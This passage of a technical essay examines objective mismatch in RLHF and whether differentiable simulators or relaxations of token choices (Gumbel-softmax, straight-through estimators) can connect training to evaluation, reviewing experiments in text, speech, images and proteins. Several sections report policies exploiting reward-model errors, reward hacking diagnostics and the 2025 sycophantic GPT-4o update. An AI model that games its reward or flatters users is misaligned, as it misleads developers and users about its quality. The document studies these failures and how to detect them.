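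But they optimized that return with PPO, a score-function method. Anand and colleagues' gradient for the outer level shows why a differentiable planner does not remove the need for one. In the notation used here, and with $Q(s,a)$ as the expected return in the real environment after action $a$, it is

$$\nabla_\psi J \propto \mathbb{E}\big(Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi_{\theta^*(\psi)}(a \mid s)\big), \qquad \nabla_\psi \log \pi = \left(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\psi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta \log \pi.$$

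Differentiable planning contributes the second equation, which carries the gradient from the probability of an action, through the planner, to the weights of the world model. The first equation is the score-function estimator again, with $Q$ estimated from what happened when the agent acted. The real environment returns a next state and a reward but no derivatives, so the agent still has to learn from sampled outcomes how good its actions were.

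## The case that RLHF has no such simulator

RLHF trains a policy on one number and judges it by others. One remedy, from robotics, is to put the final evaluation inside a differentiable program and backpropagate from it to the policy. Lambert and Calandra dismissed this idea in one sentence of their paper on objective mismatch, citing the complexity of RLHF. Their conclusion mostly holds up, but a stronger reason for it appears elsewhere in the paper.

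### Three links

RLHF has a reward model, a policy and an evaluation, and Lambert and Calandra examine the link between each pair.

Training a policy against a reward model can exploit the reward model's errors. Developers often spend extra compute searching for settings that make the reward rise steadily. Lambert and Calandra think this makes a mismatch more likely, because a reward model whose scores are easy to raise may not track the final evaluation.

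The problem between the reward model and the evaluation is that developers check reward models by measuring how often they agree with people on held-out pairs of answers. This agreement often peaks at only 60 to 75 percent, and even a higher figure would not show that the scores are a good target for training. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course notes describes this as the mismatch from model-based reinforcement learning "one level up", because developers train the reward model to classify preferences rather than to produce a good policy.

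Lambert and Calandra think the link between the policy and the evaluation "contributes the least" to the mismatch, although a mismatch is easiest to see there. They don't measure this, but the ranking is sensible. Training updates the policy using the reward model's score. If that score ranked answers as the final evaluation does, a policy that maximized it would also do well on the evaluation, so most of the gap at this link must come from elsewhere. Some of the gap may still come from the link itself, because even a perfect reward model would not help if training left the policy short of the maximum score. Lambert and Calandra mention that models trained with RLHF still needed prompts such as "take a deep breath" to reach their best performance.

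A differentiable simulator could connect training to evaluation in model-based reinforcement learning. An earlier version of the paper calls such solutions "less obtainable" given the complexity of RLHF, while the current version calls them "less desirable". The earlier wording means that engineers could not build the simulator, or could do so only at great expense, and better engineering could prove this wrong. The current wording means that developers might not want to train on the simulator even if they had it.

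The sentence cites the survey by Wei and colleagues, which does not settle either claim. The survey covers differentiable planning, but its four families of solutions do not include simulators with hand-written physics. It also assumes that the agent knows the reward function. Lambert and Calandra point out elsewhere in their paper that many remedies from model-based reinforcement learning will not carry over to RLHF, because the environment in model-based reinforcement learning supplies a true reward. RLHF's lack of a true reward matters more than complexity.

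### What the simulator would have to contain

A simulator needs a state, an action, a transition and a reward. For a single reply, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends it:

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t).$$

Appending a token to a text is simpler than any robot's physics. If a vector represents each token, appending only copies vectors, and the derivatives of the transition are blocks of zeros and ones. There are no contact forces to smooth and no prediction errors to accumulate. Lambert treats the whole reply as one action, so the standard setup has no state transitions. This makes RLHF a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which the agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward.

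In a robot rollout, a change in the state affects later states through both the physics and the policy's later choices. In text, the counterpart to the physics only carries each token unchanged to the end of the reply. Suppose a model writes a formula and then a number, and the metric reads only the number. The formula can affect the score only by changing which number the model writes. On some robot tasks, researchers cut the gradient through the policy's later choices and lost little, but cutting it here would leave the formula with no gradient. Almost every derivative that matters would therefore have to come from the language model rather than the simulator.

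Each token is a discrete action, so the gradient cannot pass back through the step that samples it. A relaxation that feeds the network a mixture of tokens can let the gradient through, but it introduces some bias.

The evaluator is harder to replace, because a person, a test program or a benchmark suite gives verdicts without derivatives. A developer could train a differentiable network to predict these verdicts, but RLHF already has such a network for human preferences, the reward model. Backpropagating through it would give the gradient of a surrogate, which would differ from the final evaluation as much as before.

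In robotics, the developer has usually written down the reward, and the hard part is predicting how the world responds to an action. When RLHF trains a model on single replies, the developer knows exactly how the "world" responds but has no exact formula for the reward. A differentiable simulator supplies derivatives of the transition, meaning the world's response to an action, which the RLHF developer already knows. Lambert and Calandra come close to this point in their conclusion, where they suggest that the mismatches may all stem from the lack of a formal objective for human preferences.

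The same analysis partly explains "less desirable". If the only available evaluator is a surrogate, more exact gradients also push the policy more precisely toward exploiting the surrogate's errors. Lambert warns in his textbook that reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit a reward function with a smooth surface. He cites no experiment for this, but the drones that hovered beside a gate to keep collecting a smoothed bonus are an example from robotics. We would need experiments to tell whether the effect is large in language models, and a smooth surrogate that closely matched the evaluation would be worth differentiating.

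### Conversations and tools

The transition stops being trivial once a model converses or uses software. In a conversation, the next state includes the user's reply. When a model runs a command in a terminal, the next state includes the output. One wrong character in a file name can replace a page of results with an error message, and no derivative connects the change in the command to the change in the output. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, discusses Search-R1, which trains a model to call a search engine while it reasons. The text that the search returns becomes part of the next state.

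Replacing the user with another language model would not make the conversation differentiable, because the simulated user also writes in discrete tokens, and each of its messages adds more breaks in the gradient path. Its behaviour is also one more surrogate for how real users behave. Software is easier to sample than people, because a developer can reset a virtual machine and run the same task many times. Repeated runs help methods that need only sampled scores, but they don't supply the derivatives that other methods require.

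This setting is becoming more important. Lambert's textbook describes how reasoning models developed into coding agents while developers rapidly increased the compute used for reinforcement learning. In 2023 the argument against a simulator was mainly about the evaluator, but for an agent that edits files and browses the web, it is also about the transition from one state to the next.

### Practical obstacles

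Backpropagating through a long reply takes a lot of memory, but the score-function estimator needs a similar amount because it also backpropagates through the network for every token. Backpropagation uses the intermediate results of the forward pass. In a network with 60 layers that represents each token by 8,000 two-byte numbers, keeping one such vector per layer for a reply of 10,000 tokens takes 9.6 gigabytes, and a real network produces several per layer. Both methods can save memory by recomputing intermediate results when they need them.

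The larger difference is that a network can process all the tokens of a finished reply in parallel to compute the gradient of the reply's log-probability, whereas a gradient that passes *through* the generation must go back one token at a time, which here means 10,000 steps. Each step multiplies the gradient by another factor, and the product of that many factors can explode or vanish, as it did on the simulated humanoid.

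Robotics researchers handled this by cutting rollouts into short windows and using a learned value function to estimate the reward beyond each window. That works less well for text, because a reward model usually scores the whole reply at the end. With windows of 32 tokens, every window except the last would get its entire signal from the value function's estimate of the final score. Wei and colleagues note that early differentiable planners also relied on short or truncated horizons. Implicit differentiation avoids the truncation, but they add that it brings its own complexity and approximations. It also requires a solution that satisfies an equation, which a sampled reply does not.

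Even if someone solved all these problems, the developer would still have to decide what to differentiate. The course notes *Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2026) advise using several benchmarks plus tests for the task at hand, since no single one captures everything. Gradient ascent needs a single number, so a developer would have to weight the results and add them up, and differentiability does not help to choose the weights. If an update raises the win rate by 3 points and lowers mathematics accuracy by 2, the total rises with equal weights but falls if mathematics counts double.

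People often choose between models based on qualities that benchmarks don't measure. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week in February 2026. In *Lecture 12*, Lambert reports that the differences in their headline benchmark scores were tiny and did not settle which one to use. By working with the models, people found that the differences that mattered were in usability and behaviour over long tasks. A simulator built from the benchmarks would have missed these qualities.

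Another concern is that an evaluation must stay unseen. If its questions enter the training data, the model can learn the answers, and the score stops measuring ability. This rules out training on the test questions by any method, but not training on the same metric with other questions. GSM8K, for example, has separate training and test problems, and the same program can check both. So the need to keep test questions unseen limits the simulator's data more than its design. This limit is most serious for evaluations with few or private questions, where the developer has nothing similar to train on.

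### The trivial environment

In an apparent counterpoint, Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, says that reinforcement learning looks rather strange for a language model that answers one prompt, because the environment is trivial. He considers it a natural choice for early work on human preferences, which used simulated robots and games whose complex environments had no usable derivatives. He adds that it becomes more natural for language models when they use external tools or converse with people.

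*RLHF without RL*, published in ICLR Blogposts, makes a similar point when it observes that two well-known RLHF libraries, trl and trlx, barely mention environments. It also describes the view that RLHF need not be reinforcement learning at all, which became more popular after direct preference optimization (DPO) arrived. DPO trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without sampling new answers from it.

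Gleave is right about the transition, and this weakens the appeal to "complexity". For a single reply, the environment only appends each token, so nobody needs to build a simulator of it. But a trivial environment does not provide a gradient. The earlier example with three tokens had no environment, only one choice and one score, and it would still have needed an estimator if the number of possible answers had been realistic. The difficulty comes from the discrete choice and the evaluator, which Gleave's observation does not change.

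His point mainly weakens the case for the techniques that reinforcement learning uses for long tasks. If a reply is one action, there is less reason to discount later tokens or to predict the value of every partial sentence, but it is harder to conclude that developers should stop sampling from the policy. *All roads lead to likelihood* summarizes a paper of the same name, which shows that RLHF and direct methods such as DPO are algebraically equivalent under certain assumptions about the reward model. Yet the two-stage methods that sample from the policy often appear to do better. The paper hypothesizes that judging an answer is simpler to learn than writing one, so learning a reward model separately makes the problem easier. This advantage of reinforcement learning would not depend on a complex environment. Lambert likewise reports that methods based on reinforcement learning continue to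 outperform simpler ones, though he admits that the benefit is hard to quantify.

### Using evaluations to detect the mismatch

Lambert and Calandra think research on regularizing or calibrating training towards the final evaluation is viable, but that, without a simulator, the link between policy and evaluation is best suited to showing signs of a mismatch. A developer saves checkpoints (copies of the policy) during training, runs the evaluation on each, and plots the results beside the training reward. If the reward keeps rising while the evaluation results stall or fall, that is a sign of a mismatch. This method works with any metric because it needs only the evaluation's value.

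*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes such checks. It treats a rising reward-model score with a flat win rate as a sign of *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. It recommends blind comparisons on at least 500 prompts, with a language model as the judge and the order of the two answers swapped to cancel any preference for position. It reserves human evaluation for choosing the final model, because people are too slow and expensive to consult during training. It also counts a drop of more than 2 percent on a capability benchmark as a concern, even if the win rate has gone up. A rule like this lets a developer watch several evaluations without adding them together.

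Scores are more precise when a test has more prompts. If a model passes about half the prompts, the standard error of its score is 8.3 percentage points with 36 prompts and 2.2 points with 500. The guide treats a win rate above 55 percent as a meaningful improvement. That threshold is a little over two standard errors from an even split with 500 prompts, but less than one with 36.

Verma encountered both the mismatch and the noise. In one run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the run was healthy. In another case, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when Verma enlarged the evaluation to 500. These results show that an evaluation during training can catch a problem that isn't visible in the reward, but that an evaluation with few samples can mislead. They come from one practitioner's experiments on one or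 a few graphics cards, so they don't establish how often such failures occur elsewhere.

*Autorubric* (2026) records a run in more detail. It trained a model on 321 prompts using scores from a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, and tested it on 81 other prompts every five steps. The validation score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. The *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, stayed bounded, and the model kept to the required format, so these two common indicators of a healthy run gave no clear warning of the decline.

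However, this was not a clean case of objective mismatch, because the training score also fell, from a mean of 0.825 in the third pass through the prompts to 0.698 in the fifth. The validation set also used a rubric score, which could show whether the gains carried over to new prompts but not whether the rubric rewarded the right things. *Autorubric* acknowledges that its diagnostics cannot rule out a badly specified reward.

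Running evaluations takes time, and some researchers have tried to do without them. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) chooses a checkpoint from the rewards that training already records. It uses the rewards on the hardest questions within a short window, such as the last ten steps, rather than an average over all questions. This takes almost no extra computation and may well pick a checkpoint that generalizes better, but it can't detect a wrong reward because it has no other measure to compare the reward with. Evaluations can also guide the choice of where to begin reinforcement learning. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on the Ling 2.0 language models, describes a test called ApexEval that is used to select the fine-tuned checkpoint to start from.

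When a developer chooses among checkpoints by their evaluation scores, the evaluation becomes a small optimization step that needs no derivative, as well as a diagnostic. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their measurement errors independent, the best score among them would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. With 500 pass-or-fail questions and a pass rate near one half, luck alone would produce an apparent gain of 3.4 percentage points. *Autorubric* therefore presents its comparisons on the selection prompts as descriptive, not as independent confirmation. A fair final score requires questions that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

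Evaluations can detect only the problems that someone thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that the update had done well on offline benchmarks and that users in trial comparisons preferred it. Expert testers said that the model felt off, but Lambert points out that no evaluation for deployment tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

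Faults that users notice after release can still influence the next round of training. Lambert and Calandra describe an outer loop in which developers collect data from users, retrain the reward model and run RLHF again, a process used with ChatGPT to reduce evasive and wordy answers. The user data carries information from the final evaluation back to the policy, so the loop needs no derivative. The process is slow, and each round can introduce a new mismatch because the reward model changes.

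## The case for making token choices differentiable

When a reward model does the scoring, only the discrete choice of tokens blocks backpropagation. Replacing that choice with a smooth operation would let a gradient pass from the score to the policy's weights. Researchers have built such replacements for text, speech and biological sequences.

### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

The pathwise estimator needs the randomness in a sample to come from noise that does not depend on the weights. For each token $k$, a program can draw a number $u_k$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $G_k = -\log(-\log u_k)$, which statisticians call Gumbel noise. If it adds this noise to the logits and takes the token with the largest total, it picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The noise is now separate from the weights, but taking the largest total is still a jump. The *Gumbel-softmax* relaxation,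 which Jang, Gu and Poole and also Maddison, Mnih and Teh proposed in 2016, replaces that last operation with a softmax:

$$\tilde y_k = \frac{\exp\big((z_k + G_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The result is a *soft token*, a list of weights over the vocabulary that add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the soft token is to a real one, and is separate from the temperature used to sample text from the finished model. Suppose the logits plus noise for tokens A, B and C are 2, 1.5 and 0. At $\tau = 1$ the soft token is (0.57, 0.35, 0.08), a blend of all three. At $\tau = 0.1$ it is (0.993, 0.007, 0.000), which is almost exactly token A.

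A low temperature brings training closer to how the finished model will be used, writing real tokens, but it makes the gradient erratic. The derivative of A's weight with respect to A's logit is $\tilde y_A(1-\tilde y_A)/\tau$. In the example, this is 0.24 at $\tau = 1$ and only 0.07 at $\tau = 0.1$. If the noise had instead left A and B tied, far ahead of C, the derivative at $\tau = 0.1$ would have been 2.5. So at low temperatures the gradient comes mainly from a few draws that are nearly tied. Developers therefore usually start with a high temperature, which gives a biased but steadier gradient, and lower it during training.

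### Straight-through gradients and soft embeddings

A language model looks up each token in an *embedding table*, which has one row of real numbers per token, and computes with that row. For a soft token, the program takes a weighted average of the rows, here 0.57 of A's, 0.35 of B's and 0.08 of C's. It feeds this average to the policy as the previous token, so the policy can generate the next one. It also applies the same weights to the reward model's embedding table and feeds that average to the reward model. Both averages use only sums and products, so the gradient can pass through them.

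The *straight-through estimator*, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013, keeps real tokens in the forward pass. The program rounds the soft token to the nearest real one, here (1, 0, 0), and uses that to continue the text and compute the score. In the backward pass, it uses the derivative of the soft token, as if the rounding had never happened. In code, this takes one line,

$$y = y_{\text{hard}} + \tilde y - \mathrm{sg}(\tilde y),$$

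where sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that the backward pass treats as a constant. The two soft terms cancel in the forward pass, but only one of them has a derivative.

To see what the policy learns from this, let $E_k$ be the row for token $k$ in the reward model's table, and let $a_k = \frac{\partial r}{\partial e}\cdot E_k$, where $e$ is the embedding that the reward model received at this position. Leaving aside the token's effect on later tokens, the gradient for its logit is

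$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\tilde y_k\Big(a_k - \sum_j \tilde y_j\, a_j\Big).$$

This has the same form as the exact gradient in the three-token example, $p_k(r_k - J)$, with $a_k$ in place of the true score $r_k$. The $a_k$ are linear estimates of how the reward would change if another token were at this position. If the estimates for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.6 and −0.4, the gradient at $\tau = 1$ is −0.05, 0.11 and −0.05. B's logit goes up even though the program wrote A. A score-function estimator would need to sample B to measure its reward.

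The main attraction of the method is that one backward pass estimates how the score would change for every possible token at every position, while sampling gives only one score for the whole answer. But these estimates are only as accurate as a linear approximation between one token's embedding and another's, and He and Wu's proof rules out any general guarantee that such derivatives give the right gradient for discrete choices.

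### GRADE

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the most direct test on an ordinary language model. Nel trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to continue film reviews so that they sound positive. Each prompt was the opening of a review from the IMDB dataset, up to 32 tokens long, and the model wrote up to 64 more. The reward model was a copy of the same network with a small classifier on top, trained on 5,000 other reviews, and it classified more than 90 percent of held-out reviews correctly. Nel trained the model with each method for 250 steps of 16 prompts, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Validation and the final test used separate sets of reviews.

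| Method | Test reward | Gradient variance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax with straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | about 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | about 1 hour |
| Gumbel-softmax alone | 0.590 | 68.44 | about 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported | about 1.5 hours |

The straight-through version beat PPO by 50 percent and REINFORCE by 24 percent. With 25,000 test reviews, these gaps are far too large to come from the choice of test prompts. The result shows that a gradient can pass through 64 consecutive token choices and still raise the score, which was not obvious beforehand.

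Nel also proposes that the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has a higher variance than the REINFORCE gradient. His own table contradicts this. Without the straight-through step, the variance was more than a thousand times that of REINFORCE, and gradient norms sometimes exceeded 200. The proposition also fails in simple cases. With two equally likely tokens, one scoring 1 and the other 0, the single-sample REINFORCE estimate of the derivative for the higher-scoring token's logit has a variance of 0.0625. The Gumbel-softmax estimate has a variance of about 0.35 at $\tau = 0.1$, and the variance keeps growing as the temperature falls, as Nel himself states in a second proposition.

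The comparison between 0.003 and 0.050 is also hard to interpret, because the numbers are labeled as variances in the table but as standard deviations in the text. Either way, low variance does not show that a gradient points in the right direction.

The temperature was scheduled to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, when the temperature was still about 1.82. At that temperature, the soft token in the earlier example is (0.48, 0.36, 0.16). The version without straight-through therefore used blends of tokens as both input and output for the whole run, so its poor result is only weak evidence of how the relaxation would perform at a lower temperature.

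A more serious problem is that the methods ended at very different distances from the starting model. The straight-through version reached a KL divergence of about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. Nel attributes this to steadier gradients that allow larger effective steps, which is plausible. But all four methods used the same learning rate, and a higher one might have let REINFORCE move further. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, tuned each method separately in their robotics comparison. The training objective also subtracted 0.1 times the divergence from the reward. If the reported divergence is on the same scale as that penalty, the straight-through version ended at about −0.2 or below on the full objective, and REINFORCE at about 0.6. A fair comparison would plot the reward each method reached at equal divergence.

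*GRADE* measures success only with the reward model used to train the policy. No second classifier, fluency measure or human reader checked the reviews, so the policy may have learned to write better positive reviews, or it may have found phrases that this one classifier overrates. The high divergence makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. The significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, so they do not measure how much the ranking would vary across repeated runs. The comparison also omits the newer score-function methods that draw several answers to each prompt.

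### Mixing soft and hard inputs

*Diffusion language models* don't have to write from left to right. They start from a row of masks, predict a distribution over tokens for every mask at once, fill in one or a few positions, and repeat until no masks remain. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) use a reward model to steer this process without changing the language model's weights. Before filling each position, their method, EntRGi, takes a few gradient steps on the logits of the masked positions to raise the reward.

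They describe two errors that pull in opposite directions. A reward model learns from real tokens only, so if it receives a blend that lies far from every row of its embedding table, its score and gradient may be meaningless. The straight-through estimator avoids this by giving it a real token, but then the program evaluates the gradient at one point and applies it at another. Both errors grow when the model is unsure which token to write. EntRGi mixes the two inputs at each position:

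$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{soft}} + w\,e_{\text{hard}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K}.$$

Here $H(q)$ is the entropy of the predicted distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and $\log K$ is the largest possible entropy for a vocabulary of $K$ tokens. For the distribution (0.57, 0.35, 0.08), $w$ is about 0.8, so the reward model mostly receives a real token. For (0.993, 0.007, 0.000), $w$ is about 0.04, so the input is nearly all blend, but the blend is itself close to a real token.

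Tejaswi and colleagues tested the method on Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion language model, generating four answers to each prompt. The table gives results at a sampling temperature of 0.7 on prompts from three benchmarks. "Reward" is the highest score among the four answers, as measured by the reward model used for steering. "Judge" is a rating from 1 to 5 by LMUnit, a separate and much larger model.

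| Method | Reward: RewardBench 2 | Reward: JudgeBench | Reward: RM-Bench | Judge: RewardBench 2 | Judge: JudgeBench | Judge: RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gradient | 2.99 | 1.65 | 5.11 | 4.15 | 3.91 | 4.02 |
| Soft inputs | 3.95 | 2.30 | 5.45 | 4.22 | 3.97 | 4.02 |
| Straight-through | 3.62 | 1.87 | 5.11 | 4.22 | 3.93 | 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 | 2.44 | 5.70 | 4.25 | 3.98 | 4.04 |

The gradient clearly raises the reward, but it makes much less difference to the outside judge's scores. On those scores, EntRGi leads sampling without a gradient by 0.02 to 0.10 points, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.03, and leads purely soft inputs by at most 0.03. EntRGi also takes more computation. With 128 tokens and three gradient steps per token, each answer needs 384 backward passes through the reward model, whereas plain sampling needs one forward pass to score it.

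Soft inputs did better than straight-through here, the opposite of the result in *GRADE*. One likely reason is that EntRGi's gradient only travels from the reward model to the current predictions, while in *GRADE* it also passes back through every earlier token, so distortions can build up. But at a sampling temperature of 0.1, straight-through gave higher best-of-four rewards than soft inputs on all three benchmarks, so neither is better in general.

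Averaged over three reward models, the judge's ratings appear to drop after four gradient steps per token. Tejaswi and colleagues take this as a sign of *overoptimization*, which means continuing to raise a surrogate after the real goal has stopped improving. The drops are small, though. On RM-Bench, with the reward model used in the table, the rating fell from 4.14 at four steps to 4.05 at five, with standard errors of 0.05.

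The steered answers can also serve as training data. In a second experiment, the researchers repeatedly generated answers with this guidance and trained the model to make them more probable. This raised the average reward by up to 0.90, or 70 percent, compared with a score-function method over the same number of steps. But the extra backward passes take time, so measured in hours, it learned faster in only one of four settings. The gradient improves the samples and does not have to pass through the whole generation process.

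*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) applies a related method to models that generate text from left to right. At positions where the model is uncertain, the method uses the reward model's gradient to propose a real token and inserts it into the text. Because the gradient only guides the search for a token, the policy never receives a blend of tokens as input.

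### Speech

The best evidence that the relaxation can improve a final evaluation comes from speech. In many text-to-speech systems, a language model turns text into discrete speech tokens, and two more networks turn those tokens into audio. Scoring the audio requires running all three networks for every sample. In *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) score the tokens instead. They train a recognizer to predict text from speech tokens and use the log-probability it assigns to the input text as the reward. Gumbel-softmax carries the gradient from this reward back to the language model. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) gives the formula with hard Gumbel-softmax, so the recognizer receives discrete speech tokens in the forward pass.

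The final test was the word error rate, the share of words that a recognizer gets wrong when it listens to the finished audio. It counts whole errors and so has no useful derivative, and Gao and colleagues measured it with recognizers that had played no part in the reward. On their base system, CosyVoice 2, the rate fell from 1.56 to 0.78 percent in Chinese, from 2.75 to 1.89 in English and from 6.91 to 5.58 on a set of hard sentences. They also compared the method, DiffRO, with DPO, starting from a version of the system fine-tuned on five speakers:

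| Word error rate (%) | Chinese | English | Hard sentences | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned system | 1.50 | 4.26 | 7.90 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| With DPO | 1.27 | 3.28 | 6.74 | 10.4 | 9.12 |
| With DiffRO | 1.09 | 2.57 | 5.83 | 8.38 | 6.35 |

DiffRO had the best result in every column. The paper did not compare it with PPO or REINFORCE, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the gradient and how much came from the new reward.

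The same paper has an example of objective mismatch. The researchers also trained the system to produce speech of a chosen quality on a five-point scale. When they asked for a 2, the predicted quality of the speech tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but another model's rating of the audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. The networks that produce the audio were trained on clean recordings, and they removed the noise that the language model had learned to add. The reward was calculated from the tokens, before these networks produced the audio, so it didn't account for the noise removal.

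The results for emotion are weaker than they look because they were not checked independently. The classifier that measured a rise in accuracy on sad Chinese speech from 0.52 to 0.76, for example, had also labelled emotions in the reward model's training data.

*CosyVoice 3* (2025) uses the same method with a KL penalty in a larger speech system, and *HPRO* (2026) extends it to emotional speech. *HPRO* uses separate networks to extract different kinds of information from the speech tokens, so that rewards for different qualities conflict less.

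### Images, DNA and proteins

Image generators were an easier case because their intermediate images are continuous. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of perhaps 50 steps. If the scorer is a network, backpropagation can run from the score through all the steps with no relaxation. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, did this with a network that predicts how people rate the beauty of an image. Their method, DRaFT, maximized that score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method.

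The full backward pass could make gradients explode, as it does in long robot rollouts. Clark and colleagues got better results by passing the gradient back through only the last few steps, and using just the last step gave the best reward for a given amount of computation. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), which introduced a similar method called AlignProp, reports that backpropagating through every step made the model collapse, so AlignProp cuts the backward pass at a random step.

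With DRaFT, the images improved at first, but then the model began to produce nearly the same high-scoring image every time. Score-function methods have the same problem, even though they don't use the exact gradient. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) shows diversity collapsing in image models trained with GRPO, a score-function method that compares several samples for the same prompt. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes rewards that keep rising late in training while artifacts appear and colours become oversaturated. The collapse therefore seems to come from maximizing one imperfect score, and it happens sooner with a more efficient gradient.

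Direct gradients have remained faster in later work. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports visible changes to images within 30 training steps, compared with more than 100 for GRPO. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) shows mathematically that GRPO on diffusion models can be seen as a noisier estimate of the same reward gradient. But GRPO avoids backpropagating through the remaining sampling steps, so it can train earlier parts of a long sampling chain.

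DNA and protein sequences are discrete like text, but DNA has only four letters and proteins have twenty. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) applied Gumbel-softmax to diffusion models for both. Their method, DRAKES, backpropagates the gradient of a predicted property of the finished sequence and adds a KL penalty to keep the sequences natural. They also ran it without the penalty and checked both versions with measures not used in training.

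For DNA, the goal was a sequence that strongly activates genes in a type of liver cell. Removing the penalty raised predicted activity from 5.61 to 6.44. But the share of sequences that an independent classifier labeled as accessible in the cell, as active ones should be, fell from 92.5 to 82.5 percent. The sequences' similarity to the most active natural ones, measured as a correlation of short patterns, fell from 0.887 to 0.307.

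The contrast was starker for proteins, where the sequence had to be stable and also fold into a given shape. Without the penalty, the predictor rated every sequence as stable, but only 34.1 percent met both conditions, about the same as the pretrained model's 34.4 percent. With the penalty, 78.6 percent did. All of these checks were computer predictions, and nobody had made the molecules. The main comparisons were with ways of steering or conditioning the model, so they don't show whether a score-function method would have done as well.

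*GRADE* also used a KL penalty, but its model still drifted far from the starting model, so a penalty doesn't always prevent drift. The experiments on DNA and proteins are more convincing because they measured what the penalty was meant to protect.

### What the scorer must be

All of these methods need a scorer with a useful derivative. The straight-through estimator produces real tokens, so a developer could run the resulting program through unit tests or show the text to a person, but neither would provide a gradient for the backward pass.

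A developer can train a network to approximate a metric that cannot be differentiated. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes LaSRO, a method for images that learns a differentiable surrogate for non-differentiable rewards. For code, the network would have to predict whether a program passes its tests, including how one wrong character changes the result.

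The scorer usually also has to share the policy's vocabulary. If the 500th row of one embedding table stands for "cat" and the 500th row of the other for "river", a soft token represents different words in the two networks. Nel avoids this by building both networks from the same model. Tejaswi and colleagues tried pairs in which only about half of the tokens matched, and gave the unmatched tokens a zero embedding and no gradient. Their method still beat plain sampling, but training with it produced smaller gains than with matching vocabularies.

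A third limit is that nothing in a reward model's training determines how it should score a point halfway between the vectors for "good" and "bad". The straight-through estimator computes the score on real text, but the derivative still describes how the score changes as the input moves away from a real token's vector, where the model's scores are untested. A reward model can therefore rank real answers well and still have poor derivatives.

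The experiments on text have also used short outputs, with 64 new tokens in *GRADE* and 128 with EntRGi. To save memory, Nel had to restrict the relaxation to the 256 most probable tokens at each step. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and a program often checks their answers. Both conditions are among those that suit these methods least.

### Soft reasoning tokens

Instead of writing its intermediate steps in words, a reasoning model could feed itself the weighted average of all token embeddings after each step and switch to real tokens only for the final answer. The reasoning would then be a smooth function of the model's parameters, so the gradient of the answer's probability could pass back through it. In practice, this uses a lot of memory. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* that Coconut, an earlier method of this kind, was limited to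 six reasoning steps.

Without randomness, there is also nothing for reinforcement learning to work with. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out that a given context always produces the same soft token, so the model cannot try out different lines of reasoning. Butt and colleagues add normally distributed noise to each soft token. If $h_t$ is the embedding before the noise, $\tilde h_t$ the one after it and $\sigma$ the size of the noise, then

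$$\log \pi(\tilde h_t) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert \tilde h_t - h_t\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Adding noise to the embeddings gives each line of reasoning the log-probability that REINFORCE needs. A program checks the final answer, and training moves the model's embeddings towards the noisy ones that led to correct answers. No gradient passes from the score through the reasoning, so the score doesn't have to be differentiable and the method can train on hundreds of soft tokens.

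Researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using either ordinary tokens or soft tokens, which are mixtures of ordinary tokens. With one attempt per problem, the two methods did about equally well. With 32 attempts, the models trained with soft tokens were more likely on average to produce at least one correct answer, which suggests that they kept a wider range of approaches. The best results came from training with soft tokens and then using ordinary tokens in the finished model. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) also uses mixtures in training and ordinary tokens afterwards.

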